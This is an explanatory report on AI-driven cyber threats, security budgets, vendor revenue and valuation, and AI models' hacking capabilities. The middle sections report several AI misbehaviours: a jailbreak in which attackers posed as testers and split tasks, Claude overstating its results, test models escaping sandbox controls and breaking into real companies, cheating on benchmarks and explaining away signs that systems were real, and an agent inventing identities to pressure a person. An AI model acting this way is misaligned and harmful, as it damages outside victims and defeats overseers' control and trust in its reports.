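# AI-driven cyber threats and the demand for security vendors

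## How security is bought, sold and valued

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from theft, sabotage and spying. Companies do part of this work themselves and buy the rest from security vendors, which sell protective software, equipment and services. Attackers now use artificial intelligence, sometimes for a single step such as writing a deceptive message and sometimes for most of an intrusion. Some investors expect these AI-driven threats to increase companies' spending on protection and, with it, the value of vendors' shares. That is not certain, because attacks, security budgets, vendors' sales and share prices do not always rise together. The outcome also depends on who approves purchases, what the products do, how subscriptions become revenue, and how revenue translates into a share price.

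### Who decides

In a large company, the chief information security officer (CISO) usually holds the security budget but rarely makes the final decision on its size. According to the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) by IANS and Artico Search, a research firm and a recruiter that survey CISOs every year, the budget figures go to the finance chief, the chief executive and the board, and much of the argument relies on ratios. The average company in that survey spent 10.9% of its information technology budget, or 0.69% of its revenue, on security. Neither ratio measures danger, so a company that sets its budget by what its peers spend will follow them up or down regardless of what attackers are doing. Firms have long followed their peers. Moore, Dynes and Chang wrote in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015) that until a few years earlier, most firms had chosen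 their defences mainly by industry best practice, without detailed knowledge of their own risk.

Annual security budgets range from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at companies above $10 billion, according to IANS's 2026 figures, reported by Jones (2026) in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*. Staff took the largest share of the average security budget in 2026, but software was only two percentage points behind at 35%, according to Muncaster (2026) in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*. One reason may be that, according to IANS and Artico Search, CISOs often find it easier to get money for technology than for another employee, which benefits vendors. The 2026 survey report also singles out two influences on budgets: ownership, which shapes a company's appetite for security, and financial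 performance, which determines whether the company can afford it.

Boards take cybersecurity seriously. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), which draws on interviews with CISOs, directors and regulators, describes it as a core concern of governance and no longer a matter for the IT department alone. Not all directors understand it well, however. Most of the experts interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, said that directors without a technical background tend to ask superficial questions or reactive ones, such as whether an attack in the news could happen to them. Some of these boards rely on the CISO to teach them how to oversee the CISO's work. A widely reported attack on another organization can therefore prompt a budget discussion in which the CISO both answers the board's questions and asks for the money.

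### What prompts a purchase

Companies tend to improve their security after an attack that harms them. In the fifth round of the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, organisations that had suffered an incident with a tangible effect were more likely to improve on all five controls in Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed standard. Organisations with only minor incidents showed no clear change. Companies also respond to attacks on others. In the third round, one large business in five had changed a policy or process because another organisation in its sector had suffered an incident.

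Much of the remaining pressure comes from outsiders with some power over the company. An insurer can ask for particular protections before writing a policy, and an auditor can record a missing one as a failing that management must explain. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey wave infographic summaries*, 55% of large British businesses said external consultants had influenced their actions on security in the previous year, 43% named insurers, 27% their financial auditors and 26% customers. These figures cover any action on security, which may have been a new password rule rather than a purchase.

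Law is a growing influence on security. In the survey's fourth round, 33% of businesses told the UK government that regulators had affected their security, up from 21% a round earlier. *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, surveyed 1,080 professionals, mostly at large enterprises, and found that compliance was the main driver of security investment, at 70%, according to the German trade magazine GIT Sicherheit (2025). The sample came from sectors that EU security law treats as highly critical, so the figure probably overstates the influence of regulation on other businesses, such as clothing chains, but a good deal of security spending would continue even if attacks stopped for a year.

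Security subscriptions commonly run for one to three years, and the end of a contract prompts customers to review what they buy, because that is when they can most easily leave, bargain over the price or add products. A company that becomes worried about its security halfway through a three-year contract can buy something extra, but it will usually keep paying for what it has. This slows any shift in spending from one vendor to another.

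### What the products do

Endpoint protection is software on laptops, servers and phones that detects and blocks programs behaving like an intruder's. A firewall lets only the traffic its rules allow pass between a company's network and the outside world. Secure remote access gives staff outside the office a protected connection to company applications. A newer form, zero trust network access, checks the user and the device, then opens one application rather than the whole network. Identity management controls who can log in and what each account may do, including accounts used by programs. Vulnerability management tools search a company's systems for software flaws (vulnerabilities) and rank them so that staff know which to patch (fix with an update) first. Data security products encrypt sensitive files, track where they go and stop them from leaving the company. Customers of managed services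 pay an outside team to watch their systems and respond to alarms.

Companies spread their security software budgets across many kinds of product. In the 2025 survey by IANS and Artico Search, the largest share, 16%, went to tools for security operations, the team that investigates alarms. The mix varies with company size. Identity management took 14% of the software budget at companies with revenue above $10 billion and 8% at those below $400 million. Platform vendors sell many of these products as one system, while specialist vendors sell mainly one kind. A threat that raises demand for identity management may therefore not raise demand for the products of a company that makes firewalls.

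### How vendors earn

When a vendor sells a firewall as a physical box, it records the revenue more or less at once. Most other security products are subscriptions. The customer signs for a period and often pays in advance, and the vendor records the revenue gradually as it provides the service. The example of an invented vendor, Larch, will show how three measures of a subscription business fit together.

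Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, is the yearly value of all the subscriptions in force on a given day. On 1 January Larch's customers hold subscriptions worth $100 million a year, so its ARR is $100 million. In the first quarter new customers sign up for $6 million a year, existing customers add products worth $3 million a year, and customers who leave or cut back take away $4 million. Net new ARR is the change over the period:

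6 + 3 − 4 = $5 million.

ARR at the end of March is therefore $105 million.

Contracted future revenue is the value of everything customers have signed for that Larch has not yet provided. Company accounts usually list it as "remaining performance obligations". If Larch's contracts have an average of a year and a half left to run, it comes to 105 × 1.5 = $157.5 million. This figure can rise without customers paying more per year. If customers who pay $20 million a year renew for three years instead of their usual one, contracted future revenue is $40 million higher than it would have been.

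Now suppose a frightening attack makes the news in the spring, and as a result Larch's net new ARR doubles to $10 million in the second quarter and then returns to normal. To keep the sums simple, every contract starts on the last day of the quarter, so each quarter's revenue is one-fourth of the ARR Larch had when the quarter began.

| Quarter | Net new ARR, calm year ($m) | Revenue, calm year ($m) | Net new ARR, year with the scare ($m) | Revenue, year with the scare ($m) |
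|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25.00 | 5 | 25.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 26.25 | 10 | 26.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 27.50 | 5 | 28.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 28.75 | 5 | 30.00 |
| Year | 20 | 107.50 | 25 | 110.00 |

Net new ARR doubles in the quarter of the scare. Revenue does not change in that quarter, and over the whole year it is 2.3% higher than it would have been. This is because revenue depends on all the subscriptions Larch has built up over the years, while net new ARR is only the latest addition. That is why investors watch net new ARR for early signs of a change in demand, and also why they can easily read too much into it. In June, nobody can tell whether the frightened customers have made extra purchases or merely bought what they would otherwise have bought in September. If they merely bought early, net new ARR would fall to zero in the third quarter and ARR would end September at $115 million, the same as in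 a calm year.

### From growth to a share price

Investors often compare vendors by their revenue multiple, the market value of the company divided by its yearly revenue. Many fast-growing software companies make little profit, so a ratio of price to profit says little about them. The multiple is largely a statement about growth. Suppose that investors want a return of 10% a year from Larch's shares, that Larch pays no dividends and issues no new shares, and that in five years, when its growth has slowed, the company will be worth six times its revenue. Then the multiple they can pay today is

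6 × ((1 + g) / 1.10)⁵,

where g is the yearly growth in revenue that they expect until then. At 20% growth the answer is 9.3. At 25% it is 11.4. With revenue of $100 million and 50 million shares, the price of a share goes from $18.54 to $22.74, a rise of 23%, before any of the extra growth has arrived.

The two growth rates come from Larch's ARR, which grew by 20% in the calm year and by 25% in the year with the scare. Investors who took one good quarter for a lasting change would raise the share price by 23%, though the scare added 2.3% to the year's revenue. They might be right if the demand lasts, but if it fades and they go back to expecting 20% growth, the shares would lose 18%.

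The multiple can also rise for reasons unrelated to security. Under the same formula, if investors come to accept 8% a year instead of 10%, perhaps because interest rates have fallen, Larch's multiple at 20% growth rises from 9.3 to 10.2. Growth that investors already expect earns them only the return they required. Someone who buys at $22.74 and sees revenue grow by the expected 25% will hold a share worth about $25 a year later, a 10% return. To earn more, they need more growth than was already priced in.

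### The size of the market

The size of the whole market is usually measured using figures from Gartner, an American research and advisory firm. According to Software Strategies Blog, which reworks Gartner's data, the firm forecast on 24 September 2026 that the world would spend $247.5 billion on information security that year and 11.6% more, or $276.1 billion, in 2027. Gartner revises these forecasts, and in July 2025 it had expected $240 billion for 2026 (Gartner, 2025).

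Gartner's total covers more than the sales of security vendors but less than what companies budget for security. Of the 2027 figure, software makes up $143.9 billion, services $101.7 billion and network security, which is mostly firewalls, $30.6 billion. The services include $31.7 billion for consulting and $34.5 billion for professional services, together nearly a quarter of the market, and much of that goes to advisers and installers rather than product makers. The total also includes security software that consumers buy for their own devices. It excludes the wages of companies' own security staff, the biggest item in a CISO's budget, so when a company responds to a new threat by hiring analysts, their pay doesn't add to Gartner's total or to any vendor's ARR.

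### Four premises

The argument that leads from AI-driven threats to higher share prices for security vendors needs four premises.

1. **AI makes attacks more frequent or more harmful.** If this is false, companies may still spend more and vendors' shares may still rise, because buyers act on the salience of a risk, meaning how much it occupies their minds, and headlines can raise that without any change in the damage.

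2. **Companies spend more on security because of AI-driven threats, real or feared.** Attacks could double and finance chiefs could still hold budgets flat, leaving CISOs to pay for new tools by dropping old ones.

3. **Established security vendors receive the extra money that companies spend.** It might go instead to new staff, consultants, young companies that are not yet on the stock market, or the AI laboratories themselves.

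4. **Share prices had not already allowed for the growth.** Attacks, budgets and vendors' sales can all rise just as the optimists predicted, and an investor who bought Larch at $22.74 will still earn no more than the ordinary 10%.

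## What counts as an AI-driven attack

Testing the first premise, that AI makes attacks more frequent or more harmful, requires deciding which attacks to attribute to AI. News coverage has applied the label "AI-driven" to a spying operation that a model mostly carried out, to floods of junk traffic from hijacked household devices, and to a week of outages that involved no attack. One way to sort these cases is to ask whether a person or an AI system chose each step.

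In an AI-assisted attack, people run the operation and use AI for some of the steps, such as writing a deceptive message or a piece of code. In an AI-run attack, an AI system chooses and carries out most of the steps with little human direction. The difference matters because skilled labour limits how many attacks criminals can carry out. A criminal who uses AI to write a fake invoice still has to do the rest of the work, so AI assistance mostly helps them get more done per hour. With AI-run attacks, one person can start dozens at once.

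The definitions depend on whether the software chooses the steps of an attack as well as carrying them out, because attack software has run unattended for decades. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without an operator, but this is automation without AI because its programmer fixed every step in advance.

### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders choose a target, get in, spread through the network, and then steal data or lock it. The most detailed public account of AI use in these stages is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its Claude models to break into organisations, and judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools.

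People chose the targets, which included technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They also had to get around the model's training, which discourages harmful work. They told the model they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent.

The model carried out most of the steps needed to break in. It mapped each target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them. In one example from Anthropic, this took the model one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Other attackers use AI to study patches, because a patch reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who is slow to install it remains exposed. Google reported in November 2026 that hackers were using language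 models in this way, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on one system after another to find out what each one opened. The operators reviewed what it had collected and decided whether it could enter the most sensitive systems. Claude then searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example of this stage, the model worked for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take.

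Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, so they need the victim to notice the attack, unlike spies, who want to copy data undetected. There is less public evidence of AI running ransomware attacks than of AI running espionage. Academic researchers have built a prototype in which a language model writes and directs the ransomware during the attack, but this demonstrates a capability in tests rather than use by criminals.

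### Botnets that use AI

A botnet is a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. Many of the machines are cheap devices, such as cameras and home routers, whose owners never changed the factory password or installed an update. A small program on each machine receives commands from a control server. The operator can use the machines to steal passwords, rent them out as relays that hide where a customer's traffic comes from, or order them all to send traffic to one address. This last use is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a service so that real users cannot reach it. The attacker does not have to enter the victim's network, because the traffic comes from devices that were broken into earlier and whose owners may never find out.

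x47.c, a botnet of Windows computers, is a hard case for the definitions. As Arghire (2026), in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*, reported in September, it can flood websites, steal credentials and relay traffic. To stay installed on a computer, it asks Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to choose among actions that its authors defined in advance. So an AI system does choose a step, but it chooses from a menu that people wrote, and the choice concerns how to hold on to a machine rather than whom to attack. A conventional program could make the same choice with a few fixed rules, though perhaps less well. That makes x47.c AI-assisted. It would come closer to AI-run if the model could invent its own actions or pick the victims.

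TuxBot v3, a botnet from 2026, is easier to classify because its developers used AI to help build it but not to run it. Researchers at the American vendor Palo Alto Networks found that a language model had written some of the code. The developers forgot to delete a safety disclaimer the model had added, and several functions did not work.

In the other case, Trend Micro, a Japanese vendor, obtained the session logs of someone who ran a botnet by giving an AI system orders in everyday Russian. The operator would ask which machines were online, or what files were on a particular doctor's computer, and the AI would translate the request into commands. When the hijacked machines lost contact, the AI found that an old control server was interfering and told its user to shut it down. The user did so ten minutes later, and the machines came back. Although the AI typed every command and at one point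 directed its user, a person still chose whose files to look through, so this attack too was AI-assisted.

### The record botnets

The botnets behind the largest denial-of-service attacks of 2025 and 2026 are a separate case. The best known is Aisuru. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) reports that it used more than 500,000 hijacked internet-connected devices and Android systems and produced about a third of the attack traffic on the network of Arelion, which runs part of the internet's international backbone. The largest attack Arelion saw reached 6.1 terabits per second. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, measured an attack of 31.4 terabits per second in late 2025 and linked it to Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf. Attacks of this class have become common. *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* ("A terabit per second is now the norm") (Antipov,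 2026) puts Cloudflare's count at more than 930 in half a year.

Police in several countries acted against the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets in late March 2026. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported no improvement in Russia. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) credited the police with some effect but reported that very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers had made attacks more intense.

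AI probably wasn't needed to reach this size, which depends on the number of devices and the speed of their connections. If half a million devices together send 6.1 terabits per second, each sends about 12 megabits per second, which many home broadband connections can manage. At 31.4 terabits per second, each sends about 63 megabits, which a good fibre line can manage, and a larger botnet would need less from each device.

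The methods are also old. Cloudflare reported a 215% rise in DNS amplification in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). In this technique, which criminals used long before chatbots existed, the attacker sends small queries to the servers that look up internet addresses and forges the return address so that the much longer replies go to the victim.

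Even so, botnets in general are still often labelled as AI-driven. In July 2026 Netscout, which sells protection against denial-of-service attacks, doubled its capacity to absorb them. Trade press coverage such as *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets* (Kerner, 2026) presented this as a response to AI. Three months later, *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered Netscout's own data on the growth in attacks and attributed that growth to botnets, attack-for-hire services and residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. Somebody may well have used a language model to write part of Aisuru's code, as TuxBot's developers did for theirs. But there is no good public evidence that AI chose the targets or directed the attacks of either Aisuru or Kimwolf, and without such evidence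 they count as ordinary botnets, though exceptionally large ones.

### How much of the espionage campaign was AI's work

The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the strongest known case of an AI-run attack with a hostile group behind it. It had roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

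It is less clear what that percentage measures. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of activity, which peaked at several requests per second, too fast for a person to type. In the two examples above, people's share of the working time was even smaller, somewhere between 1% and 14%. Their share of the decisions was much larger. People picked the targets, approved each move from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and made the final decision on what to take. The campaign meets the definition of AI-run because Claude chose and carried out most of the steps, but people made nearly all the choices that determined who was harmed.

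Security specialists raised several doubts at the time. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as network addresses or code samples, that would have let others investigate. The attack was also noisy, which is odd for spies. Critics asked why a Chinese state group would use an American company that could watch what it typed, when it had plenty of Chinese models to choose from. These doubts do not disprove the campaign, but every figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the model and used the same report to recommend AI for defence.

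Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its results. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The toolkit consisted overwhelmingly of free testing software that anyone can download. This makes the operation less technically impressive, but more worrying because other groups could assemble something similar.

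### Intrusions without a criminal

In 2026 models went further than this with no hostile group behind them. During cybersecurity tests in July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of this to cheating on the tests. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents (models that act through software tools) improvised a message board to help one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. Some of the agents looked for answers on other companies' servers. OpenAI described the results as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

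The attack looked like any other to Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not know at first who was behind it. When its staff tried to use a leading American laboratory's model to defend against the attack, the model's safeguards interfered, so they turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company described three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Each time, the instructions had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. In the most damaging case the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude took credentials from the real one and reached a database with several hundred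 rows of live data. In another, it published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. (It had not yet reached the third.)

Anthropic first explained these as mainly operational failures and said the models had believed the simulation story. In September it withdrew part of this explanation, after finding a fourth case and analyzing the first three more closely. The closer analysis suggested that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise.

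Other laboratories had similar incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords, and stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a flaw in an outside company's service. The Google, Meta and Anthropic cases all occurred in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Ortutay also described an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in which an agent that had deliberately been given internet access invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent got into the statistics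 portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June and opened non-public files. The government heard about it months later, and the prime minister complained that this had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). These cases bring the total to at least eleven incidents.

These intrusions were more fully AI-run than the espionage campaign, judged by who chose each step, because in several of them the model also chose the real victim. People had told most of these models to break into something, but no one had told them to target Hugging Face.

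Whether these incidents count as attacks is disputed. Ross McKerchar of the security vendor Sophos thinks the label is misleading and, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, described the OpenAI incident as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". On this view, laboratories are responsible for fixing the problem by sealing their test environments properly, and other companies shouldn't need to buy another security product for it. The models were also running without the safeguards that the public versions have. On the other hand, a credential is still stolen even if nobody meant any harm, and the weak passwords that let Claude in would have let a criminal in too. The incidents provide little evidence of how often criminals attack, but better evidence of what criminals could do with a comparable model and no safeguards.

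### Outages without an attack

On 11 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. By 17 November, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) had also had outages. The following day, Mathis (2026) published *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, whose title reflected a widespread suspicion that AI was behind the failures.

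*The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) points out that, by the organisations' own accounts, none of these outages was an attack. The causes were a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage, and the US government said there was no indication that the failures were connected. Companies don't always tell the truth about such things, but hiding an attack would require several of them and the government to keep the same secret.

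AI does have an indirect connection to at least one of the outages. It had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations were hurrying to install the patches. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had failed to restart after this patching, including at the NSA, which itself spoke only of scheduled maintenance. An outage like this is a real harm connected to AI, but it involves no attacker. An actual attack did come to light in the same month, when Grantham-Philips and colleagues confirmed that someone had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. Their account did not tie the breach to AI, and nobody had publicly identified the culprit.

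### How the count changes

The table applies four definitions to these cases, from loosest on the left to strictest on the right. The first definition counts a case if coverage has linked it, or cases of its general kind, to AI.

| Case | Linked to AI in coverage | AI helped with at least one step | AI chose and carried out most steps | AI-run, with people who meant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 outages | Yes | No | No | No |
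| Aisuru and Kimwolf | Yes | No evidence | No | No |
| TuxBot v3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| x47.c | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Botnet run in everyday Russian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Laboratories' own models | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **7** | **5** | **2** | **1** |

Depending on the definition, the same seven cases include anywhere from one to seven AI attacks. The total also depends on the unit of counting. The espionage case can be counted as one campaign, about 30 targets or a handful of successful intrusions, and the laboratories' row holds at least eleven incidents. Botnet attacks can far outnumber all the others. Cloudflare counted 18.2 million denial-of-service attacks in the third quarter of 2026, so a vendor that attributed 1% of them to "AI-driven botnets" would add 182,000 AI attacks to its quarterly total.

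The stricter counts are probably too low, because AI's role is hard to see from outside. A deceptive email doesn't show who or what wrote it. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used its own service, Claude, and it acknowledged that it sees only what people do with Claude. A group that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record of that use with anyone else.

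## What AI models can do for attackers, and the rush to patch

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from tests of AI models rather than from observed attacks. These tests measure what a model can do when given a task, often with its safeguards switched off. They don't show how often criminals have used the model, or whether they could get access to it. A model's capabilities can still cost companies money before anyone misuses them, because when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone who runs that software needs to patch it.

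### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Testers put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short prompt to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

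In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, this method found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost.

The bigger change was in writing exploits. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines the damage an exploit can do, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. In the FreeBSD operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gave a stranger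 on the internet complete control of certain servers, with no human help after the first request. It did less well against Linux. After several thousand scans, it had found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but had not managed to exploit any of them remotely. Its successful Linux exploits worked only for someone who already had access to the machine.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which makes the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, combined about fifteen public and private tests into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The margin of error was wide, from three to thirteen months. Most of the tests measure exploitation, so the review supports Anthropic's account of that skill.

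Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. In May, serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a search that well funded would have found more flaws with an older model too. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview gave them five reports, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier went further than Epoch AI and said it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The curl result supports him, though one unusually clean program is a small sample. Epoch AI thought the practical gain might be fewer false alarms, which would save time for the people who check each report.

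### Newer models and tougher tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the tasks a model can complete four times out of five, where length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure its limit. AISI also caps how much text a model may process in this test to keep results comparable, and it warned that lower-budget tests can make models look weaker than they are, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

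AISI's harder tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must take over step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six out of ten attempts, and a second range in three out of ten. By July, four publicly released models had completed The Last Ones, the best in seven out of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart.

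These networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody defends them, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack begins with access already gained. A model that succeeds has therefore shown that it can take over a small, poorly defended network once it has a foothold. Many small businesses have networks like that, but a large bank does not.

Later models have improved further. Irregular, the contractor that built several of the tests from which models broke into real companies, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra against 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular saw no success against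 fully hardened targets and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The best scores also belong to models that criminals cannot freely use. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's safeguards stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on the first prompt of every attack task when the user had no special approval. Security testers Anthropic had vetted could complete 34 of the 50 tasks with the same model.

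Anyone can download open models, so their developers can't restrict who uses them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not refuse to attempt attacks when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It was also tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The leading models reached the final stage, running code of their own choosing, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on short tasks and seven on the ranges. The lag was six to ten months in 2025, though AISI cautioned that open models may not match the latest jumps in capability as quickly. If the lag holds, restricting a model gives defenders only months to prepare.

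### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic is trying to use those months by giving Mythos-class models to organisations that make or run important software, so that they can fix it before attackers have comparable models. The project began with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Most companies never got the model itself. In August, Anthropic began scanning enterprise customers' code with the newer Claude Mythos 5 and sending them the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

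In October Anthropic said that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. Of the combined total, more than 33,000 had been rated high or critical. The Hacker News notes that the figures came from a survey of only some partners, and that Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

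There is no comparable total for repairs. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot count those fixes. A few partners have published results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of its coordinated vulnerability disclosures for open-source software, which is often written by volunteers. The table shows the latest figures beside those from May, when Coopersmith (2026) shared the first counts with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The figures cover flaws of every severity.

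| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as share of reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws has tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reporting.

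Not all of the backlog is dangerous. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared how Claude and the software's maintainers rated the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own May figures show a similar gap. Outside reviewers confirmed that only 62% of the supposedly serious flaws they checked were serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so competes for the same customers' attention, but this comparison uses Anthropic's published records. His count of fixes is harder to assess. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard shows 629, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two.

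### From a discovery to a purchase

A newly found flaw creates work for companies even if no criminal ever uses it. The finder first reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write a patch. For serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, this took two weeks on average, presumably not counting flaws that are still unpatched. Once the maintainers release the patch, each company that runs the software has to install it before attackers find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

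By convention, people who find software flaws withhold the details for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to install it. That delay protects users only if attackers need the details to write an exploit. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, all patched more than a year earlier. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One complicated exploit took it under a day and cost under $2,000, given only the flaw's public reference number and the patch. Such work had previously taken a skilled researcher days to weeks.

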